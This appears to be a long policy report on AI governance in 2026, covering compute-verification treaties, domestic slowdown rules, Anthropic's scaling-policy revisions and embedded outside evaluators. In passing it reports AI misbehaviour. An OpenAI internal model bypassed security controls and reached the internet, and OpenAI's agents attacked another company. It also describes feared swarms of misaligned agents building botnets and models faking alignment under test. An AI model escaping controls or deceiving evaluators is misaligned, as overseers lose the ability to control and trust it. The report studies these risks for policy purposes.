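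The same framework would require a federal evaluation of each frontier model before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The rule's effect therefore depends on how many models the agency can examine. If it can examine two at a time and needs six weeks for each, it will finish about 17 a year. If developers release 30, the other 13 will reach the public without a finished evaluation. Fixing this requires faster tests and people trained to run them, which better drafting of the rule can't provide.

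Test methods have to come first because auditors need a written standard to train on. This preparation also affects when enforcement begins, since a legislature that saw a working audit profession would have less reason to delay enforcement for as long as Illinois did. In the earlier hazard model, with a 10% annual chance of a law and a 20% annual chance of dangerous capability, cutting the delay between enactment and enforcement from 18 months to six raises the chance of timely enforcement from 25% to 30%.

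### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is the most detailed plan for the second job, making strong action possible. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, but finds it plausible enough to aim for. *Plan A* is written as a story to apply "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy proposal by outlining in detail how it might work in practice. Hamamoto sets out the story year by year.

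| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the US election |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts; both declare their computing power and pause new training |
| 2030 | AI research restarts in the open under four principles |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and countries stop making it more capable |
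| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence, AI far beyond any human expert |

Under the deal, companies that bought chips equal to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100, worth about $100 million, first publish their large purchases and sales. Within a year, the rule extends to every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries compare what sellers and buyers declared, and each side of the deal sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies can keep running existing models for customers during the pause, but inspectors install devices in the data centres to show that nobody is training new ones.

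If this works, it will be because frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips and only a few factories make them. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. The monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

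In the scenario, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the total. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the figure at 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Even 1% is a lot of chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's stock, 1% is 2.8 million. Alexander reports the team's estimate that a cheater with 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan's timetable relies on that estimate.

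Four principles govern the research that restarts in 2030.

1. **Buy time.** Governments forbid the rapid "intelligence explosion" that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. Progress continues at something like its historical pace.
2. **Total research transparency.** Developers publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Rivals and outsiders can then spot a dangerous method or a hidden loyalty.
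3. **Diffuse AI broadly.** Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up, so that no single firm or president controls the only powerful AI.
4. **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it get destroyed.

The fourth and strangest principle is that each power builds its new data centres where its rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The deal needs this because computing power keeps growing while the deal holds. Kokotajlo thinks that a race resuming after a collapse could have ten or even a hundred times as much, and so would go faster than the race the deal had stopped. The owner would rather destroy its data centres than lose them, and could do so with nobody inside.

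Under the plan, AI systems as capable as top experts would be working on alignment by 2035. They would run inside guarded data centres, monitored by systems from other companies. If they don't solve the problem, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that happens. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world gets such a deal and avoids total catastrophe. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that recommending what would be good is still worthwhile, even when the audience probably won't listen.

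### Would either government sign?

Alexander thinks China might agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that what China would gain makes American agreement unlikely. China would get access to American algorithms, time for its firms to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions the US is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to China. Verification can't resolve this conflict, because it only lets each side check whether the other is keeping a deal they have already made.

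The best reply is that the American lead may be worth less than it looks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts China four to eight months behind and notes that US companies are far from able to keep out a hostile state's spies. If China would steal the models anyway, an American president gives up little by sharing them. But the president would have to believe this, and it would be hard to open a negotiation by admitting that the country can't protect its most valuable technology.

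*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, which is that the plan has no decision procedures. The plan details how to make computing power visible to governments. But two countries that can see everything could still disagree about whether a new method is safe enough to allow, and the plan would need a way to settle that. The gap matters most after 2030, when the parties must repeatedly decide how fast to let capabilities rise.

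A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement questions the scenario's political assumptions. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China, while most politicians still treat the two as separate subjects. The commenter also wonders why a president who had become frightened of AI companies wouldn't simply take them over, which voters might find easier to understand than a treaty.

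Some readers prefer the second principle, transparency, to the proposal as a whole. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports it because people could find out what is frightening in AI research and stop doing it. Transparency is also the part that a government could adopt without China's participation.

### Regulating at home first

The deal in Plan A might well come late. It is signed in 2029, and in the scenario AI would otherwise have automated its own research in 2030. But Kokotajlo's median estimate for that milestone is the end of 2028, so he sees about an even chance that it comes before 2029. Automating research doesn't mean an AI can cause a catastrophe, but his team expects that ability to follow within about a year if nobody slows down.

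This helps explain why he now wants the United States to regulate at home before approaching China. The August post offers four versions of a domestic rule and describes them as much less worked out than Plan A.

| Rule | What companies must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They can stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Spend, say, 70% of computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research | Gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, when time is worth less |
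| Older models only | Use no model for AI research that finished training less than about nine months ago | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk that outside assessors estimate below a limit | Companies can put pressure on the assessors |

The team would start with the pause as a temporary measure, then move to one of the two middle rules, with the risk ceiling as the final goal. With minimum shares, regulators would not have to argue about which research counts as safety research, an argument they would probably lose. Companies must publish what they do with the 25%, so a company that used it to make its models more capable would also help its competitors. Hamamoto reports that at a Senate hearing in September, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading laboratories spend about half their computing power on AI research, and suggested cutting this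 to about 10%.

The risk ceiling would be high. The post's example allows each of three companies to run a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If those risks are independent, the total passes 40% in about 17 months. The post compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It still treats 40% as an improvement on the 75% it assumes for a full-speed race. The post's figures are only examples, and Eli Lifland's estimate of the risk under domestic regulation was higher, at 55%.

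The usual objection is that China would win. The team replies that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Stopping would therefore gain at most about a year, while an international deal could gain many.

The post claims that the government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. This may be true technically, but political obstacles remain. Congress hasn't passed even a disclosure law, and the president prefers voluntary accords. The Commerce Department set an encouraging precedent in June, when it took only days to suspend two of Anthropic's models. A frightened president could probably impose a pause much faster than Congress, but could also lift it just as quickly.

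### Halting instead of slowing

Technical governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop further AI progress until the world knows how to make AI safe. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's disclosure duties begin, and check compliance by tracking chips. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI.

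The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, but they think racing is worse. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

Plan A comes close to this position. It includes an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, and says this might be better than the plan it recommends. It doesn't recommend the halt because a deal might not last long enough. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one lapsed in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. At 2% a year, the chances are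 80% and 55%, which makes a halt look much more reasonable.

What happens after a collapse matters as much as its date. Under Plan A, researchers would have spent the intervening years studying fairly capable systems, so they should know more about alignment than they would under a halt. But anyone who wanted to race would also have more chips, unless the self-destruction scheme worked. Plan A is therefore better if alignment research needs capable AI to work on, while a halt is better if it mainly needs time and thought.

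The two camps also disagree about algorithms. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that limits on giant data centres won't protect anyone if researchers publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear secrets, which is nearly the opposite of total transparency. One reply was that if both governments learned of such a method, each could run it in secret, and the deal would again depend on trust. Kokotajlo said he was open to harsher limits if there were political will for them, but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

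### More research or more advocacy

Both treaties need political will that doesn't exist. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that the AI governance field should move resources from research to advocacy, because another policy paper does little if nobody is pressing legislators to act on the existing ones. He had a stake in this, since he had to raise money for his group. Still, Congress in 2026 has had dozens of AI bills and no shortage of ideas, roughly as he would have predicted.

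In the terms used above, Green-Lowe thinks $a$ is low and neglected. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that safety policy lacks political leverage, which is a reason to doubt that money can raise $a$. Politicians respond to people who can help or hurt them, and an advocate with only a good argument can do neither. If he is right, a researcher who retrains as a lobbyist will get into meetings but change few votes.

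The fate of the Great American AI Act fits Leicht's argument. Hashim wrote in June, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that safety advocates would not decide whether it passed. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Neither obstacle had much to do with AI safety, so better safety arguments would probably not have changed either party's position.

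But leverage can change. After an election in which most voters told pollsters that AI and data centres mattered to their choice, advocates have more to offer a candidate than they had a year earlier. Employees of the AI companies may have even more leverage, because companies can't ignore the people who build their models as easily as they can ignore a think tank. More than 1,000 employees signed the open letter to ask the government to support an international effort to pace AI development, and if the reports from the Senate are right, one researcher's resignation did more to start bipartisan talks than any policy paper.

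Leicht's argument is therefore stronger against spending more on ordinary lobbying than against advocacy in general. It supports looking first for people who already have leverage and finding out what they need, which may be research. For example, a senator who has agreed to sponsor a bill may need someone to define "critical safety incident" within days.

### Objections to early rules

Many people who take AI risk seriously still oppose early regulation, partly because they worry that the first rules will target the wrong thing. A computing threshold set today may miss a dangerous model that someone trains with less computing power in 2029, and Felten's case shows how long a badly aimed clause can last. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency tighten or loosen technical definitions, and by making the law expire unless they renew it. But the agency could then raise a threshold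 under pressure, and the law could expire in the year it is needed.

Early rules also have drawbacks that arise before anyone can see a benefit. AI might speed up medicine and economic growth, and Alexander, though he supports Plan A, thinks that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. The Institute for Progress would make the limits conditional. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and a company would face incentives to move resources into applications or safety only if it crossed a threshold. If the risk never appears, companies bear little burden beyond being measured. This answers the objection well if the measurements work, but a model that behaves differently under test could cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

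Advocates can also lose credibility when they warn of a near-term catastrophe. Suppose an advocate says, correctly, that there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe within three years. There is a 70% chance that those years will pass safely, and many listeners will then conclude that the advocate was wrong. They will take the next warning less seriously, even if the danger has grown. Kokotajlo's team faces some of this risk, because its 2025 scenario was called *AI 2027* and in its new one AI research is automated by default in 2030. The team can fairly reply that it never claimed certainty and that, by its own count, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the first scenario.

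Forecasts that are incidental to a proposal can do as much damage. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who doubted that an economy could grow 50% in one year in any realistic scenario "that isn't really science fantasy". The case for inspecting data centres doesn't depend on that growth figure, but a reader who finds it absurd may reject the inspections too. An advocate who needs a law soon would be wise to leave it out.

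The most serious worry is that rules made in a hurry will concentrate power. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. In a letter that month, a group of senators accepted that government "cannot be passive" but questioned the process behind the June order against Anthropic and its lack of transparency (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A president who can stop any model without giving reasons can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current path opens more.

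How much power a rule gives the government depends on its form. AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing shares applies to every company alike and that cheating would be fairly easy to prove, whereas a risk ceiling depends on an assessor's judgement, which is hard to prove biased. This is an argument for blunt rules when the government is untrustworthy, even though a well-run risk ceiling would be better. People who want speed also need the drafters from the first strategy, because without a statute, fast action means executive orders, which leave the most discretion.

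### When a race makes regulation useful

In a game-theory model that The Anh Han and colleagues developed in 2019, rules can help or harm depending on how risky carelessness is and how near the prize is. Teams race for a large prize, such as supremacy in some field through AI. A careful team takes safety precautions at every step. A careless team skips them and works $v$ times as fast, but with probability $q$ it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains.

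In this example, two teams are so close to a prize that the small profits along the way don't matter. The prize is worth 1, and each team's payoff is its expected gain per unit of time.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | $\tfrac12$ | $0$ |
| **You are careless** | $(1-q)v$ | $\tfrac12(1-q)v$ |

If both are careful, each gains $\tfrac12$. If both are careless, each gains $\tfrac12(1-q)v$. So both do better by being careful when

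$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

But a team can't choose for its rival. If it gives even odds to the rival being careful or careless, caution has the higher expected gain only when $\tfrac12 > \tfrac32(1-q)v$, or

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the thresholds for the chance of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of disaster is enough to make teams careful, and a rule adds little. Between 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each has an incentive to be careless, so an enforced safety rule makes both better off. Below 33%, both teams are better off if both are careless, so the rule makes them worse off.

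When the prize in a race is far away, the profits along the way matter more and teams have time to respond to each other. Han and colleagues found that in such races, a team that stays careful only as long as its rival does can keep the race safe, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. Outside rules may be unnecessary in such races. In a later version of the model, society would gain from more risk-taking in some long races.

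In the model, carelessness benefits the racing teams when the chance of disaster is below 33%, but that doesn't make a 33% risk acceptable for AI. The calculation counts only the teams' gains, and in the basic version a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. If a disaster would also kill people outside the race, regulation is worthwhile at much lower risks.

"Early" also has a different meaning in this literature, where it describes a prize that teams can reach soon. In this report, an early law is one that arrives before AI can cause a catastrophe. When the prize is near, teams are least likely to restrain themselves and a rule is most likely to be needed, but legislators have the least time to pass one. If Kokotajlo is right about 2028, AI companies are in a short race, and his case for a quick and crude domestic rule is stronger than his case for a treaty.

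### What is left if the law does not come

Some of this work keeps its value without a law. A company can run a good test whether or not anyone requires it. Auditors who trained for a federal mandate could still work in Illinois, or for a developer that wants to reassure its customers, though far fewer would find work than under a mandate. AI Futures Project recommends that companies try a 5–20% minimum for published safety research now. If they did, the research would exist even if Congress never acted. The project admits that companies are unlikely to share much information voluntarily, because sharing it doesn't help them compete.

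Verification devices may be the best investment for someone who is unsure when governments will regulate AI. Astral Codex Ten says they need one to two years of development, so they have to exist before a president asks for them. Rival companies that wanted to slow down together could use the simpler devices to check on each other without a treaty.

Political work doesn't last as well. A draft bill is worth little until a legislature takes it up, and an adviser loses contacts when officials leave. Alexander justifies the effort with Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people adopt whatever plausible plan is available. On that view, a treaty text that nobody wants in 2026 is still worth having in case a crisis comes. But the text only helps if the crisis leaves time to use it and someone has kept it up to date. A computing threshold written in 2025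 may be useless by the time a president asks for it.

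## Strategies that expect law to come late: company commitments as a stopgap

Binding rules may arrive only after AI systems can cause a catastrophe, so many planners rely on stopgap measures, which are company or industry practices meant to reduce risk until law takes over. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making this case. He wrote in September 2026 that because passing laws can take time and AI is advancing very quickly, companies should set standards together in the meantime.

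Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On his estimate, federal law will probably come too late for this danger, because even if the new Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act in its first month, developers would have up to a year to publish the safety frameworks it requires.

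In the usual plan, one company first promises to add safeguards or stop work when a model reaches a stated capability, and its rivals copy the promise. Legislators then make the practice compulsory, which should be easier once most of the industry follows it.

The plan also needs the companies to keep their promises for as long as the gap lasts. Suppose each company has a yearly hazard $w$ of dropping its commitment or badly weakening it, and the stopgap fails as soon as any of $n$ companies does so. If the law becomes enforceable after $t$ years, the chance that the stopgap lasts until then is

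$$e^{-nwt}.$$

The table uses an invented hazard of 20% a year.

| Years until enforcement | One company must hold out | Three companies must hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 55% |
| 2 | 67% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 9% |

A stopgap that seems reliable for one year is therefore unreliable over four, especially if several companies have to keep to it. The formula treats the companies as independent, but each one that drops its commitment gives the others a reason to do the same. Anthropic's promise to pause, the best-known commitment of this kind, lasted 29 months.

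### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. Under the policy's if-then rules, Anthropic had to meet a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

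The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what safeguards models several generations away would need.

Anthropic (2026) explained the theory of change behind its original policy when it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Inside the company, safeguards would become a condition of launching a model, so staff would have to build them faster. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape new laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use its test results to persuade companies and governments to act as well. Some of the highest-level safeguards, such as protection against misuse by hostile states, would probably be too difficult for one company, but Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help.

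The policy assumes that government help will come when AI reaches a certain level of capability, rather than in a certain year, so the faster AI improves, the less time governments have to prepare.

### Where the theory held up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pushed the company to build safeguards. To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement.

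The thresholds were less useful than Anthropic had hoped. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but a developer that can't tell whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case to present to rivals or legislators.

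Governments also moved more slowly than the policy needed. Anthropic concluded that getting them to act is "a long-term project" that doesn't happen by itself as AI becomes more capable. That conclusion contradicts Matthew Barnett's argument, made in the same year as the first RSP, that better models would bring regulation more or less automatically.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were getting closer to the higher safety levels. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights from theft, in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Read strictly, the old policy could therefore have required Anthropic to provide security that no company can currently provide, and then to stop work when it failed.

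### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic says it could have avoided this problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rewrote the policy instead.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm | Anthropic may continue if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor |
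| Highest safety levels | Anthropic expected to meet them, though it had barely defined them | They become recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic will do alone |
| Future safety work | Safeguards that models had to have | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are not hard commitments |
| Reporting on risk | A forerunner published in May 2025 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

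The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported the change shown in the table's top row. Transformer's article, *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* both treated the weaker pledge as the main news, although Anthropic's announcement gave more space to the new reports and roadmap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its attempt to restrict itself in any important way, and concluded that "the experiment is over". He accepted that the company had technically reserved the right to change the policy and could still make good decisions without a binding promise, but said outsiders would have to decide how far to trust it.

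This criticism is fair, and Anthropic's explanation supports part of it. The company relaxed its 2023 pledge when it realised that government help was further away than it had expected. A longer wait for regulation makes a stopgap more necessary but also harder to keep. Anthropic therefore relaxed the pledge in the same situation where anyone counting on it to last until regulation arrived would have needed it.

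Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July, which makes five in under twenty weeks. The chapter headings are the same as in version 3.0, including an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Frequent revision can keep a policy up to date, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to know what the company will have promised by the time a dangerous model exists.

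### The case against pausing alone

The main defence of version 3.0 is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in frontier AI. The same argument applies to competition among American companies.

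How strong this defence is depends on the length of the pause. Let $r_{\text{own}}$ be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company stays ahead, $r_{\text{rival}}$ the risk if its rival leads, $q$ the chance that the pause hands the rival the lead, and $b$ the reduction in risk from safety work done during the pause. Pausing alone makes things worse if

$$q\,(r_{\text{rival}} - r_{\text{own}}) > b.$$

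Suppose the risk is 30% if a less careful company leads and 20% if the careful company does. If the careful company is four months ahead, a six-week pause might have a 5% chance of losing the lead, so it would have to lower the risk by half a percentage point to be worthwhile. A year-long pause might have a 90% chance of losing the lead and would have to lower the risk by nine points. This supports dropping a promise to stop for as long as necessary, but not ruling out every pause.

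The argument has a weakness that no calculation can fix. Every company can think of itself as the careful one and assign the higher risk to its rivals. If they all do so, each will keep going to stop the others from winning, sincerely believing that it is making the world safer. A company that stays at the front also speeds up the race. Amodei (2026) concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argues that the leader can also pull others towards better safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it.

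### The stopgaps of 2026

By mid-2026, the companies were looking for ways to slow down together. Quartz reported that in June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier work. In July, company staff followed with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,224 signatures according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It called for the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories don't want a pause now but want the option of one later, with a third party to support it.

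Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

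Anthropic committed only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, while Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. The other two steps need governments, and the two most important ones, the United States and China, were unwilling. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

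At the end of September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee at each company. The Accord extended some form of outside checking to companies that had not made Anthropic's or OpenAI's pledge. But it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

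### How much time the pauses bought

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's complaint that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

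Anthropic's main pause came in November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times) says the delay was for at least six weeks and helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

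That is a substantial result for six weeks, although we can't tell from the count how many of the issues were serious. The pause was short compared with the time Amodei wants. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take about nine six-week delays, and rivals would have to wait too. If the length of tasks that rivals' models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks.

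Anthropic also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei recommends that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 120 days and makes no progress on the next until it can use the latest one. A 14-day wait would make each cycle 12% longer, and a 60- to 90-day wait would make it 50–75% longer. The real slowdown would be smaller, since staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

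The 14-day figure roughly reflects how long Anthropic thinks it can wait alone, and the 60-day figure reflects how long it would agree to wait if everyone had to comply. Amodei says the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn and said they meant to slow down rather than stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it delayed training their successor.

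### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators address both OpenAI's complaint that a company can't see what its rivals are doing and a problem with companies' own safety reports. Amodei admitted the second problem: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. Access must cover how Anthropic trained a model and how its safeguards work.

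Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. In the lowest, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

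Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Withholding architecture could matter, because a change in architecture might make a model dangerous or hard to monitor. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about the companies choosing their own reviewers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the laboratories are doing something good but have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

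The arrangement has already produced information that outsiders could use. In November, the month of Anthropic's stock market debut, METR published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company might have preferred not to disclose that while going public.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Placing a team as large as METR's at each of the six Accord signatories would also require 36 people who can tell when a test of a frontier model has failed.

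### Do voluntary measures bring law closer?

People who favour stopgaps say that company commitments show legislators what works. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and Anthropic says its own policy helped inform them. California's history fits this account. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which went well beyond what companies were already doing, but signed SB 53, which mostly asked for frameworks that the leading companies already had. The two bills differed in other ways too, so the comparison proves little by itself.

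In the state laws, legislators copied the easiest part of company practice, publishing plans, and left out Anthropic's promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. If legislators adopt only what companies already do comfortably, voluntary practice helps a law pass but also limits what the law can require.

A law modelled on company practice can end up weaker than that practice. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). thezvi objects that Anthropic uses one document to comply with the law and another to run itself. From 1 January 2026, California could penalise developers for breaking their published frameworks. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic weakened the promise to pause that it had made in the RSP.

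Research on other industries also gives reason to doubt company commitments. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time for members who did badly, so poor performers could join to protect their reputation. The White House Accord also has no real penalties for companies that do badly.

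*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models a different effect, in which companies restrain themselves just enough that campaigners no longer find it worthwhile to fight for a law. Both sides can gain, since they save the cost of a political fight. Data on toxic chemical releases were consistent with companies cutting pollution more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. Self-restraint works less well for AI, because restraint by some companies doesn't protect anyone from a developer that hasn't joined them.

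There are few signs so far that the stopgaps of 2026 have satisfied legislators. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from 3 September, called the summer's incidents a warning shot, although the companies involved had published safety policies. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and promoted a bill to ban superintelligence. The effect on President Trump is harder to judge. He already preferred voluntary accords, and having one to point to may make it easier for him to refuse a statute.

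Restraint can also turn companies into supporters of regulation, because a company that already limits itself gains from a rule that holds its rivals to the same limits. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, after its own agents had attacked another company that summer. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and safety thresholds, and says public authorities should be able to block unsafe models. He also says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

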